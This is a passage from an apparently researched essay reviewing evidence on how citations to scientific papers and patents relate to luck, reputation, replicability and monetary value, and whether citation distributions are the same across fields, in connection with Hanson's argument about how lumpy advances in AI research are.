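The results also cast doubt on some of the older evidence for the Matthew effect. When Azoulay and colleagues matched the investigators with similar scientists but did not match their papers, the investigators' later papers seemed to gain about ten extra citations each. More than a third of this advantage disappeared when both papers had to come from the same journal. However, the main test could understate the effect of fame, because everyone in it was already successful and the design deliberately excluded the money and students that fame attracts.

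### Newspapers and journals

Publicity may have a larger effect than prizes. Traag describes a study of research coverage in the *New York Times*, which once stopped publishing for three months while its editors kept choosing papers to write about. Those papers got no publicity from the newspaper, so their citation counts indicate how often such papers would be cited without coverage. Papers that the newspaper did cover received 73% more citations.

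The journal a paper appears in also affects how often it is cited. A few articles have appeared in two journals, and the version in the more highly cited journal has attracted more citations. Traag compared citations to early online versions of papers with citations to the same papers after publication, and also concluded that the journal itself has an effect. A citation count may therefore partly reflect the decision of a few editors and reviewers, who often disagree with one another.

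### Scientists who came second

Being first also attracts attention, even when the lead is only a few weeks. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Journals require scientists to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that keeps it secret until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had finished work on the same or a very similar protein before a rival's result became public. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

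In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures a week apart in 2013. The Irvine team published first, in *Science*, and its paper received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden team's paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

This was fairly typical. On average, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, which gave it 44% of the pair's total. The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein guessed, on average, that the loser would receive 59% fewer. Most of the actual gap arose because losing papers were less likely to get into top journals. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only 4%.

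Reputation made a larger difference. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. It may be fair to give the second team less credit, because its structure adds little that is new. The advantage of well-known laboratories is harder to justify, unless their papers were otherwise more useful.

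Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later papers, and those new to the field received 34% fewer. This fits Merton's view that small differences early in a career can grow, although the study can't separate the effect of lost reputation from that of lost money or motivation.

### Findings that failed to replicate

Researchers can also check whether citations go to true findings by replicating studies, which means repeating them to see whether the results hold. Results often don't hold, and in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), only 151 of 274 claims from social-science papers did.

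Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, counted citations to 80 papers from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Three earlier projects had tried to replicate these papers. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. For comparison, a typical paper in *Nature* or *Science* received around 40 citations a year, and one in a leading psychology journal received three to six.

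The difference remained after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a sample of later citations to the failed papers, and only 12% mentioned the failure. Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand had predicted fairly well which results would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they note that their data can't establish the cause. Another possible explanation is that surprising results attract more readers and are more likely to be flukes.

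The press release misreported 153 additional citations as "153 times more". The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out this mistake in a blog post, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024). He also objected to classifying a paper as replicable or not by whether a single replication crossed a statistical threshold. With only 80 papers, misclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

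Other studies have found milder results. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 psychology papers before and after a failed replication and estimated that the failure lowered citations by 14%, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the loss grew with time. Scientists seem to react to failed replications, but slowly. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* finds no relation in psychology between a paper's citation count and whether its result replicates.

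These studies leave it uncertain whether false findings gain more citations than true ones, but true findings don't seem to have much of an advantage. This is a problem for the premise that larger advances gain more citations, because a false finding can greatly influence later work without being an advance in knowledge. The problem may be smaller in machine learning, where other laboratories can often test a new method by running it.

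### How much of the inequality attention could explain

Most of these effects are modest compared with the differences in citations between real papers. Under the typical lognormal distribution, a paper at the 99th percentile has 14 times as many citations as the median paper, while coverage in the *New York Times* multiplies citations by only about 1.7.

A rough calculation shows how much of the inequality such advantages could explain. For typical citations, the logarithm of the count has a variance, σ², of about 1.3. If chance gives half of all papers an advantage that multiplies their citations by k, this adds

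(ln k)² / 4

to the variance. By this formula, newspaper coverage would explain about 6% of the variance, a major appointment 2% and winning a race 1%. Even these figures are generous, because far fewer than half of all papers get newspaper coverage or have an author who is about to become famous. To produce the whole variance, papers would need about eleven independent chances at a lucky break, each of which doubled their citations.

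There is also direct evidence that citations partly track influence. Traag mentions a study in which highly cited papers were more likely than others to have influenced the work of the people who cited them. In another, researchers chose from pairs of papers the one that had influenced their own work more. Their choices agreed only weakly with citation counts, but when they had written both papers, they more often chose the more cited one.

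Luck could still be important despite these modest effects, because most of these studies measured averages. In the urn with two identical papers, the average difference between A and B is zero, yet one of them ends up with at least 90% of the citations one time in five. Hill and Stein's average split of 56 to 44 could likewise come from races that nearly all ended close to that split, or from many lopsided results in both directions. To measure luck, researchers would have to examine how widely citations vary among papers with the same content, much as Salganik and colleagues did by letting the same songs compete several times.

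Hanson's comparison between fields can work even if luck and careless citing affect citations, but only if merit also has a visible effect on the distribution. If feedback mostly determines the distribution's shape, and is about equally strong in every field, AI research would look ordinary in his test even if it were not.

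## The case that patents point to the largest inventions but understate them

Unlike a paper, a patent has a monetary value as well as a citation count, so we can check whether highly cited patents also earn more. If they do, citations must reflect more than fashion.

Most economists who have compared the monetary value of patents with their citation counts found that more valuable patents receive more citations. But value is far more concentrated in a few patents than citations are, so a patent worth a thousand times as much as another may have only a few times as many citations. On this view, citations help identify the largest inventions but badly understate their size.

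### Four ways to estimate what a patent is worth

Owners seldom sell a patent by itself, so economists usually have to infer its private value. One method uses the renewal fees that owners in many countries must pay to keep a patent in force, which usually rise as the patent ages. An owner who pays a $1,000 fee presumably expects to earn at least that much from another period of protection, while an owner who lets the patent lapse expects to earn less. Economists can estimate how values are distributed from the share of patents that owners renew at each age.

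Renewal records cover nearly all patents, including the worthless ones, but they reveal little about the most valuable. The owners of a $1 million patent and a $1 billion patent both pay every renewal fee, so estimates of the top of the distribution depend mainly on the curve the economist assumes. Renewals also measure the value of the legal protection, which may be much less than the value of the invention. For example, a company that can keep a process secret loses little when its patent lapses.

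Another method is to ask patent owners what their patents are worth. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) uses a survey of owners of German patents applied for in 1977. Owners gave the lowest price at which they would have sold the patent if they had known how profitable it would be, choosing among five ranges from under 40,000 German marks to over 5 million. Unlike renewal fees, a survey can distinguish a valuable patent from an extremely valuable one. However, the answers are guesses about a sale that never happened, and the top range has no upper limit.

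Licence income avoids guesswork because it records what somebody paid. Scherer and Harhoff also used the royalties that Harvard University received between 1977 and 1995 on 118 bundles of patents. Universities license their inventions because they don't manufacture anything, but a company that uses its own invention may never license it, so its best patents may be missing from such data. Contracts also often set one price for many patents. Vigil and Zhang (2022) reviewed the research on patent values in *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* to help courts divide up such payments.

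### Reading patent values from share prices

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, used the stock market instead. The US patent office normally announces new patents on Tuesdays. If the owner's shares then do better than the market over three days, the patent may be part of the reason. Kogan and colleagues estimated the value of each patent as

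value = 1/(1 − π) × 1/N × E[v | R] × M

Here M is the company's market value on the day before the announcement, and R is its return over the three days minus the market's. E[v | R] is the part of R that the patent probably explains, and N is the number of patents the company received that day. Investors had often expected the patent, so the share price already included some of its value. Kogan and colleagues put the average chance of success, π, at 56%, which makes the first factor about 2.27. If a company worth $1 billion receives two patents and they explain a 0.3% gain, each patent is worth about $3.4 million.

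In rare cases the reaction is easy to see. In November 2001 Amazon received a patent on using the contents of electronic shopping carts to recommend products, and its shares rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its market value. But Kogan and colleagues estimated that patents account for only about 1.5% of the variance in these three-day returns, and they had to filter out the rest as noise.

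The method covers 1.8 million patents granted between 1926 and 2010. It estimates that the median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars and the patent at the 99th percentile $121 million. From the 1st to the 99th percentile, the estimated value rises about 12,000-fold, but the return credited to the patent rises only about tenfold. Most of the difference must therefore come from the company's market value (M) and the number of patents it was granted that day (N), so a minor patent owned by a very large company can look more valuable than an important one owned by a small company.

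The method can also hide differences in value between patents. When a company receives 20 patents on the same day, the method assigns each a twentieth of their total value, even if one is worth more than the other 19 combined.

### How unequal patent values are

Despite these differences, every method shows that a small share of patents holds much of the value. Scherer and Harhoff examined eight datasets of company and university inventions, and the top 10% of inventions captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. The table adds estimates from other studies that Vigil and Zhang review, including renewal estimates for France, Britain and Germany that the economist Ariel Pakes published in 1986.

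| Evidence | Share of value held by the top 10% |
|---|---|
| Renewals, Germany (Pakes) | 47% |
| Renewals, Britain (Pakes) | 56% |
| Renewals, France (Pakes) | 69% |
| Renewals, US patents issued in 1986 | 70% |
| Stock-market reactions, four fields of US patents | 52–60% |
| Owner survey, German patents | 84% |
| Owner survey, related US patents | 81–85% |
| Royalties, Harvard | 84% |
| Royalties, six US research universities | 91.5–93% |

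In Pakes's estimates, the less valuable half of patents held 2% of the total value in France, 3% in Britain and 7% in Germany. The survey and royalty data show more inequality than the renewal data, perhaps because they can show differences in value among the most valuable patents.

These values are more unequally distributed than citations to papers. In a lognormal distribution, the top 10% hold 48% of the total if σ is about 1.2, and 93% if σ is about 2.8. The typical σ for papers is 1.14, so only the most equal of the eight datasets resembles paper citations.

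Scherer and Harhoff concluded that a government research program with many failures may still be a good one, because a few large successes can cover the cost of the rest. But even funding a large number of projects won't make the overall result predictable, since it depends so much on whether one of them is a huge success.

Hanson wanted to know whether patents in AI are more unequal than patents elsewhere. Research on other fields suggests the answer could depend on the method. Mark Schankerman estimated patent values from French renewals, and Vigil and Zhang calculated from his figures that the top 10% held 55% of the value in pharmaceuticals and at least 80% in electronics. When they used stock-market values for US patents, the shares were 57% in pharmaceuticals and 60% in electronics. A study of European renewals and applications found a share of about 85% in both fields. Electronics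 might be more unequal than pharmaceuticals, and the stock-market method might hide the difference by dividing each day's gain equally among that day's patents. Or the French figures might be unusual.

### Citations and the value of CT scanners

*Patents, Citations and Innovations* (Trajtenberg, 1987) used computed tomography (CT) scanners to test whether citations reflect an invention's benefit to society. CT scanners combine X-ray measurements into an image of a slice through the body. Trajtenberg had already estimated how much buyers gained each year from better scanners, using the welfare measure described earlier. He compared these gains with the 456 patents he found in the field.

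The number of patents was a poor guide to how much buyers gained. Patent applications peaked in 1977, after most of the gains had come. Among patents owned by scanner manufacturers, the correlation between the yearly number of patents and the gain to a typical buyer was about −0.08. Counting each patent once, plus once more for every citation it received, raised the correlation to 0.69.

Trajtenberg then asked whether the tenth citation to a patent means as much as the first. He raised the number of citations to various powers and looked for the highest correlation with the gains. The best power was 1.3, which gave a correlation of 0.81. If value rises in this way, a patent with ten times as many citations is worth about 20 times as much. In the published version, *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990), he likewise concluded that each additional citation carries more information than the one before.

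Godfrey Hounsfield, the inventor of the CT scanner, applied for the first CT patent in 1971, in the United States. It received 72 of the 901 citations within the field, or 8%. If value is proportional to citations to the power of 1.3, the patent accounts for about 16% of the field's value. Simple citation counts would then correctly rank it as the most important patent but give it only half its share of the value.

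The exact power is much less certain than the general pattern. Trajtenberg had only ten yearly observations, and 1974 and 1976 together supplied nearly 80% of the total gains. He also tried many combinations of powers and time lags, and the highest of many correlations tends to be too high. Still, the correlation was about zero for simple counts and 0.69 for counts that include citations, which is a large difference.

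### Citations and private value

Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency And The Value Of Patented Inventions*, compared citations with private value, using value estimates for 964 inventions from the United States and Germany. The owners had renewed the German patents for the full term, so none of these inventions was obviously worthless. Even within this select group, inventions with higher estimated values had received more citations. Patents that owners renewed for the full term also had more citations than patents they let lapse.

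Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market value and patent citations*, studied 4,864 American manufacturing companies. Among companies with similar research spending and similar numbers of patents per research dollar, those whose patents averaged one more citation each had market values about 3% higher. Patents received only about three citations on average, so one more per patent is a large increase.

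Among companies below the median of about six citations per patent, those with more citations were worth no more than those with fewer. Companies with 11 to 20 citations per patent were worth 35% more than those with fewer than five, and companies with more than 20 were worth 54% more. These percentages apply to whole companies, including their factories and debts, so they don't show how much a highly cited patent is worth compared with an ordinary one. They do suggest that most of the information about value is in the highest citation counts.

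The source of a citation also matters. Hall and colleagues estimated that an extra citation per patent from other organizations raised a company's value by 4.3%, while an extra one from the company's own later patents raised it by 10%. A company that often cites its own patents may be building a position that competitors can't easily enter. The advantage of self-citations disappeared for companies with around 1,000 patents, which often cite themselves simply because they own so much of the earlier work. This is a problem for forecasters because the citations that best predict private value may show the least influence on other people's work.

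Kogan and colleagues estimated the value of individual patents and again found that more valuable ones received more citations. But one more citation was associated with only 0.1% to 3.2% more value, depending on the calculation. In their data, the patent at the 99th percentile of value was worth 38 times as much as the median patent, while the patent at the 99th percentile of citations had 14 times as many as the median, after adjusting citations for the year of issue.

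There are also striking exceptions. In 2001 IBM received a patent on a system for reserving a place in the queue for an airplane toilet. The patent has received 21 citations, which puts it in the top 20% of patents from its year. IBM's share price fell slightly when the patent was granted, and the company later stopped paying the renewal fees.

A more serious challenge comes from early results by Abrams, Akcigit and Grennan, which Kogan and colleagues mention. Using private data on the licence fees that individual patents earned, they found that citations rise with a patent's value up to a point and then fall, so the most valuable patents have fewer citations than moderately valuable ones. One possible reason is that some owners use patents to keep competitors out. If a patent discourages others from working in an area, few later patents will cite it.

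Licence fees measure value more directly than share prices do, so this result deserves weight. But a private collection of licensed patents may differ from patents in general, and Kogan and colleagues found a positive relation in a far larger sample. The disagreement matters more than an exception like the IBM patent, because an inverted U means that citations fail to identify the most valuable patents, the ones a forecaster most wants to find.

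### When an average never settles

Money and citations differ most at the very top. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated tail indices for both. Their citation data came from the European and US patent offices and from Trajtenberg's CT patents. Their financial data were owners' valuations from the Netherlands and Britain and a small set of Harvard licence revenues. The tail index was between 3 and 5 for citations, but only about 0.7 for financial returns.

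An example shows why a distribution with an index below 1 has no finite average. Suppose 10,000 inventions are worth at least $1 million each and their values follow a power law. With an index of 0.7, each tenfold increase in the threshold leaves about 20% of the inventions above it. Each band in the table below therefore has about a fifth as many inventions as the band before it. But the inventions in each band are worth ten times as much on average as those in the band before, so the band's total value is about twice as large.

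| Value of each invention | Number, index 0.7 | Total value, index 0.7 | Number, index 3 | Total value, index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 million | 8,005 | $23 billion | 9,990 | $15 billion |
| $10–100 million | 1,597 | $46 billion | 10 | $0.15 billion |
| $100 million–1 billion | 319 | $92 billion | 0.01 | $0.0015 billion |
| $1–10 billion | 64 | $184 billion | 0.00001 | $0.000015 billion |

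With an index of 3, almost all the value is in the first band, and the rest hardly matters. With an index of 0.7, every new band adds more than the last. In symbols, the average value in millions of dollars is

1 + ∫₁^∞ x^(−α) dx

If α is above 1, this equals α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 when α is 3. If α is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit.

Real values can't grow without limit, since no patent is worth more than the world economy. In practice, though, the average value of past inventions is a poor guide to the value of future ones. With an index of 0.7, a sample 100 times as large would typically have an average about seven times as high, because it would probably include a more valuable invention. However large the sample, its total value would on average be only about 3.3 times that of its most valuable invention. Trajtenberg notes that Scherer raised this possibility in 1965 and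 warned against trusting averages from small samples of patents.

### Whether the tail is really that heavy

Silverberg and Verspagen agree that patent values look roughly lognormal over most of their range, and a lognormal always has a finite average. According to Sanditov, an earlier study of German patents found that a lognormal fitted even the valuable ones best, but Silverberg and Verspagen think a power law fits the top of the range better if the researcher starts the tail at the right point.

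A tail index below 1 does not prove that the average is infinite, because a sample from a lognormal, which has a finite average, can also produce one. If the top 10% of patents hold 84% of the value, as in the German survey, a lognormal would need a σ of about 2.3. In a very large sample from this lognormal, the usual tail-index formula, used in the earthquake example, would give about 0.9 for the top 10% and about 1.3 for the top 1%. The Harvard collection is too small to estimate the index that far into the tail.

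The starting point of the tail might also explain part of the gap between the indices for citations and financial returns. Millions of patents have citation counts, so researchers can study the top one in a thousand, but with a small survey they have to start much closer to the middle. For a lognormal, moving the starting point from the top 10% to the top 0.1% raises the estimated index by a factor of about 1.7. The indices for citations are four to seven times as high as the index for returns, so returns still seem to be much more unequal than citations, even if their average is finite.

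The citation index is uncertain as well. Hall and colleagues fitted a power law to the citations of about a million US patents and got an index of 1.8, but they add that a formal test would reject the power law. A quarter of these patents had no citations, and only four had more than 200.

### How much citations might understate value

The tail indices allow a rough estimate of how badly citations understate value. It requires a strong assumption, which is that a more valuable patent always receives more citations, without exception. The top 1% by value would then also be the top 1% by citations, and the same would be true of every other group at the top. If v is a patent's value, c its citations and β the tail index for citations, then

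v^(−0.7) ∝ c^(−β), and therefore c ∝ v^(0.7/β)

With β between 3 and 5, an invention worth ten times as much as another would receive only 1.4 to 1.7 times as many citations. The last column of the table uses the lower index from Hall and colleagues.

| Ratio of values | Ratio of citations, β = 5 | Ratio of citations, β = 3 | Ratio of citations, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
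| 100 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 15 |

In the other direction, with β between 3 and 5, a patent with twice the citations of another would be worth roughly 20 to 140 times as much. The calculations about Hanson's argument at one point assumed that an advance must be four times as large to gain twice the citations. For economic value, a factor of four may be too low.

Trajtenberg's results imply a much milder correction. With a power of 1.3, a patent with twice the citations is worth about 2.5 times as much. The two estimates measure different things, since Trajtenberg compared yearly totals of social value within one technology, while Silverberg and Verspagen compared the returns on some patents with the citations to others, across many technologies.

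Value and citations are not perfectly correlated, which weakens the inference from the tails. Luck and fashion bring some patents far more citations than their value justifies, which widens the spread of citation counts. Without that extra spread, citations would rise even more slowly with value than the table suggests. But owners make mistakes when they estimate value, and large overestimates could make returns look more unequal than they are, in which case the table exaggerates how slowly citations rise with value.

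Silverberg and Verspagen's comparison shows that citations are much less unequal than returns, but it doesn't show that the most cited patents are the most valuable. Neither tail index would change if patents' citations were unrelated to their value. The studies of scanners, surveys and share prices provide evidence that the most cited patents are the most valuable, and the inverted U is evidence against it.

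Even if the assumption were nearly true, citations would be a weak way to pick out the largest inventions. Luck that doubled a patent's citations would be enough to hide a tenfold difference in value.

### Why value is not the same as technical size

An economist who knew the exact private value of every patent still couldn't infer from those values how much each invention improved performance, because private value depends on many things besides the technology.

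The size of the market affects how much an invention earns. In *Leveraging Knowledge Networks*, Mastrandrea, Montobbio and colleagues (2025) studied patents behind vaccines that use messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. Scientists discovered the molecule in 1961, but its use in medicine received little attention for decades, partly because it was unstable and provoked immune reactions. In 2022 Pfizer sold nearly $40 billion worth of its COVID-19 vaccine. Without a pandemic, the same technology would have earned far less that year.

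The vaccines also show how hard it is to assign value to a single patent. Mastrandrea and colleagues identified 151 groups of patents at the core of the technology, which cited 2,416 earlier groups. They estimated that universities, governments and research centers supplied at least 27% of the outside knowledge the vaccines drew on. But much of the money went to the companies that eventually sold a product. A forecaster who looked only at returns would see one enormous success in 2021 and 2022, although the technology had developed in many steps over many years.

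Trajtenberg's data on scanners suggest that citations are less sensitive to market size than monetary value is. The best-fitting power of citations was 1.3 for the gain to a typical buyer, but only 1.1 for the total gain, which also depends on the number of buyers. Citations may therefore be a better guide than revenue to how much an invention improved the product, although ten observations are too few to establish this firmly.

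A patent's private value also depends on how much it legally covers. In August 1990 a small biotechnology company, Genex, received a patent on a kind of engineered protein, and its shares rose 67% more than the market in three days. A patent lawyer told reporters that the patent's claims would "dominate the whole industry", because other companies would have to negotiate with Genex. Investors were reacting to the news that Genex could charge others for the protein, not to any change in how well it worked.

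A patent on a minor improvement can be very profitable if it blocks competitors, as Kogan and colleagues point out. In some industries, companies collect patents mainly to bargain with one another. A computer may use technologies that many companies have patented, so each company needs patents of its own to trade for permission to use the others' technologies. Hall and colleagues think this may explain why the number of patents mattered considerably for the value of computer companies while citations mattered little. In pharmaceuticals, where one patent can protect a whole product, the effect of citations on company value was more than 50% above the average.

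Competition can instead push private value down. Trajtenberg reports that scanner manufacturers as a group made no net profit during the years he studied, even though buyers gained a great deal, so profits would make one of the most important medical inventions of the century look like a failure. *Patenting with the stars* (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2023) found a similar divergence over a longer period for inventions that make workers' output more valuable instead of replacing the workers. These inventions had become more important over time, as measured by their novelty and influence on later patents, while their market value had fallen.

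Finally, many inventions have no patent, sometimes because the inventor prefers secrecy. Hall and colleagues admit that economists have little idea how well patents represent inventions as a whole, because nobody systematically records unpatented ones. Autor and colleagues note that patents also leave out open-source software, which has become increasingly important. A free program that thousands of companies depend on could have enormous social value without appearing in any distribution of patent values.

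## Whether the same citation curve in every field says anything about the size of advances

Even if citations understate the largest advances, Hanson could still use them to compare fields. He based that comparison on the finding that citations are distributed similarly in most fields, which he quoted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, from a review in *Science*. The original study is ten years older than the review and covered only a few fields.

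### Fourteen fields on one curve

In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) counted citations to papers published mostly in 1999. The papers came from 14 of the subject categories that the Web of Science database uses to sort journals, from mathematics to tropical medicine. In the raw counts, a paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering.

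They then divided each paper's citations, c, by c₀, the average for papers from the same field and year:

c_f = c / c₀

The average was 5.65 citations per paper in aerospace engineering, so a paper with 20 citations there had a c_f of about 3.5. In developmental biology the average was 38.67, and a paper with 100 citations had a c_f of only 2.6. After each paper's citations were divided by the average, the curves for all 14 fields nearly coincided. So did the curves for papers from 1990, 1999 and 2004 in the three fields where Radicchi and colleagues compared years.

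A single lognormal with σ² = 1.3 (σ = 1.14) fitted the combined data well. Separate fits for each field gave values of σ² from 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anesthesiology. Some of these estimates are imprecise. The value for mathematics was 1.3 ± 0.4, so there could be a fairly large difference between mathematics and another field that the data don't show.

The sample is also a poor guide to AI. Its only computing category was cybernetics, with 704 papers, all from 1999. The top 1% of that group is seven papers.

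### How much the most cited papers hold

The fitted width determines what share of citations the top papers hold. For a lognormal, the share is

Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the cut-off for the top group, which is 2.33 for the top 1% and 1.28 for the top 10%. The formula works because counting citations instead of papers weights each paper by its citations. In a lognormal distribution, this weighting moves the bell curve of the logarithms to the right by σ standard deviations without changing its shape, so the cut-off is only z − σ standard deviations above the new mean.

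With σ = 1.14, the top 1% of papers hold Φ(−1.19), or about 12%, of all citations. The table gives the shares for the lowest, the common and the highest values of σ² that Radicchi and colleagues found.

| σ² | Share of top 0.1% | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 9% | 39% |
| 1.3 | 3% | 12% | 44% |
| 1.8 | 4% | 16% | 52% |

These shares agree with a much larger count. In *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates* (2010), Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues counted the citations that 3.7 million articles from 1998 to 2002 each received in about five years. On average, the top 9–10% of articles in a sub-field held about 44% of the citations. About 69% of articles had fewer citations than the average, compared with 72% in a lognormal with σ = 1.14.

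Real counts also support Hanson's claim of a small share of citations for the few most cited papers, but not for the top tenth. In the data of Radicchi and colleagues, the most cited mathematics paper had 191 of about 50,000 citations, or 0.4%, and the most cited cybernetics paper had 1.7%. The highest share for one paper was 4.6%, in a neuroimaging group of only 444 papers.

In the larger study, Albarrán and colleagues also estimated how heavy the tail is. They could not rule out a power-law tail in 140 of the 219 sub-fields. On average, these tails covered 2% of the articles and 13.5% of the citations, and the tail index was usually above 2.5. With an index of 2.5 and a tail of that size, the top one in ten thousand articles would hold about 0.6% of citations. That is close to the 0.5% under the usual lognormal and far below the 4.6% under a power law with an index of 1.5. So within a single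 field, citations are about as evenly spread at the top as Hanson assumed.

### Fields that depart from the curve

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the comparison for 184 fields, each with at least 1,000 papers from 1999. Across all fields together, 10% of papers had more than 2.36 times their field's average number of citations. If every field followed the same curve, about 10% of the papers in each field should pass this threshold. Chance alone would put about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%, but they found 55. The proportion ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood.

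Fields that stood out among papers from 1999 tended to stand out among papers from 1994 as well, so the exceptions were not due to chance. Most of the fields with a high proportion were in engineering, materials science and the social sciences, where papers receive few citations. Waltman and colleagues suggest that a few highly influential papers may really dominate some fields more than others.

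Uncited papers may explain why petroleum engineering, second on the list, would rank among the lumpiest sciences if citations measured lumpiness. Waltman and colleagues included uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. In aerospace engineering, about two-thirds of the papers had no citations. If the remaining third followed the usual curve exactly, about 12% of all aerospace papers would pass the threshold, and the actual figure was 13.3%. When Waltman and colleagues dropped uncited papers from every field, the number of exceptional fields fell to 23, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

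Whether to count uncited papers matters to a forecaster. If two-thirds of papers are uncited and the rest follow the usual curve, the top 1% of all papers hold about 23% of citations, while the top 1% of cited papers hold about 12%. It isn't obvious which figure is right, because an uncited paper may be a very small advance or no advance at all.

The threshold also makes this test insensitive to differences in lumpiness, which are what matter to Hanson. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, 8.7% of papers have more than 2.36 times the average number of citations. With σ = 1.6 the proportion is 9.1%, and with σ = 2 it falls to 7.6%, because a few very high counts raise the average and leave more papers below the threshold. A field with σ = 1.6 would therefore look normal in Waltman and colleagues' test, even though its top 1% of papers would hold about 23% of citations. So Hanson can't count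 all the 129 fields that passed as evidence that lumpiness is the same in every field.

### A rescaling that removes the evidence

Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A reverse engineering approach to the suppression of citation biases*, responded to such exceptions with a more flexible method. They analyzed nearly 3 million papers in 172 categories and matched papers by rank. If 1% of agronomy papers had at least a certain number of citations, they paired that number with the one that 1% of all papers reached. Nearly every category obeyed the same kind of rule,

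c′ = a × c^γ

where c′ is the count in the category, c is the matching count among all papers, and a and γ are constants for that category. Reversing the rule, by calculating (c′/a)^(1/γ), put almost all categories on one curve. Radicchi and Castellano concluded that citation distributions are universal in the sense that they belong to one family.

This kind of universality doesn't help Hanson. The constant a adjusts the level of citations, but γ adjusts their inequality, which is what he wanted to compare. For two lognormals, γ is the ratio of their widths. Radicchi and Castellano designed the rescaling to give every field the same inequality, because they wanted a fair way to rank papers and assumed that all fields matter equally. *Mathematical proof concerning the additivity problem of nonlinear normalized citation counts* (2025) adds that counts rescaled in this way can't be meaningfully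 summed, so they can't be used to calculate top shares.

The values of γ are more informative than the common curve. Most were near 0.85, but for papers from 1999, γ was 0.77 in agronomy and 1.19 in software engineering. In each of six years, it was at least 1.04 in software engineering. If 0.85 corresponds to the usual σ of 1.14, a γ of 1.19 implies a σ of about 1.6. The top 1% of software engineering papers would then receive about 23% of the field's citations, roughly twice the usual share.

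This conversion is rough. Radicchi and Castellano included uncited papers, which may account for some of the difference, and a formal test rejected the lognormal in 95% of categories for 1999. Still, citations seem noticeably more unequal in a computing field than in most fields, which the sample of 704 cybernetics papers did not show.

### Fields that grow

Citation inequality also changes as a field grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers collected 8.6% of the field's citations when it produced about 10,000 papers a year, 11.9% at 50,000, and 16.7% at 100,000. As it grew, this one field covered about the same range of inequality as all the fields studied by Radicchi and colleagues.

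Chu and Evans think readers who face too many new papers turn to the ones everybody knows. They can't exclude other causes, although the effect of field size remained when they accounted for time passing. If they are right, a fast-growing field such as machine learning could develop unusually unequal citations without any change in the size of its advances. Hanson's test could then count against him just because the field had grown.

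Citations became more equal over the twentieth century, according to a study Traag describes. At first a few percent of papers attracted 80% of citations, but by the Second World War it took 25–30% of papers to reach that share. In the 1920s about 70% of papers went uncited for five years, compared with 10–30% in the 2000s. Traag also reports that the ratio of references to papers predicts fairly well how many papers go uncited. Longer reference lists may therefore explain much of the change, so it needn't mean that science became less lumpy. Even so, Hanson's statement that citations are equally lumpy in every period is too strong.

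*Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) says it is still an open question whether one curve fits all fields. An approximate similarity would be enough to compare fields, but it is more important to know what produces that similarity.

### Similar appeal, different ways of spreading

*Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (Golosovsky, 2020) offers the most detailed answer. It follows 40,195 papers in physics, 6,313 in mathematics and 3,043 in economics, all published in 1984, for up to 28 years. In Golosovsky's model, a paper gains citations in two ways. Some authors find it directly, for example in a journal or a database, and cite it. Others find it in the reference list of a paper they are already citing and cite it too, which Golosovsky calls an indirect citation.

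Direct citations depend on the paper's fitness, η, on the average length of reference lists in the field, R₀, and on the paper's age. If indirect citations simply grow in proportion to direct ones, the total after t years is

K = η × R₀ × B(t)

where B(t) is the same for all papers of the same field and year. The field's average is η₀ × R₀ × B(t), where η₀ is the average fitness. Dividing one by the other gives

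K / average = η / η₀

Reference lists and age have dropped out, leaving only fitness. Golosovsky estimated that fitness follows a roughly lognormal distribution, with σ = 1.13 in physics, 1.10 in economics and 1.08 in mathematics. He attributes the three fields' shared curve to the similarity of these distributions.

The fields differ in how knowledge of a paper spreads. The chance of an indirect citation rises slowly with the citations a paper already has, in proportion to

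1 + b × ln K

and b is larger in fields with longer reference lists. The effect is small for ordinary papers but large for famous ones, some of which keep gaining citations long after others have faded. Six years after publication, the three fields still fell on one curve. Later, their tails separated. The common curve is therefore least reliable for the most cited papers, which are the ones a forecaster would look at.

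Counting citations over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem. Waltman and colleagues found much larger differences between fields when they counted citations for three years instead of ten, possibly because so many papers had hardly any citations yet. Hanson's five years of machine learning papers may therefore be too few to tell an exceptional field from an ordinary one.

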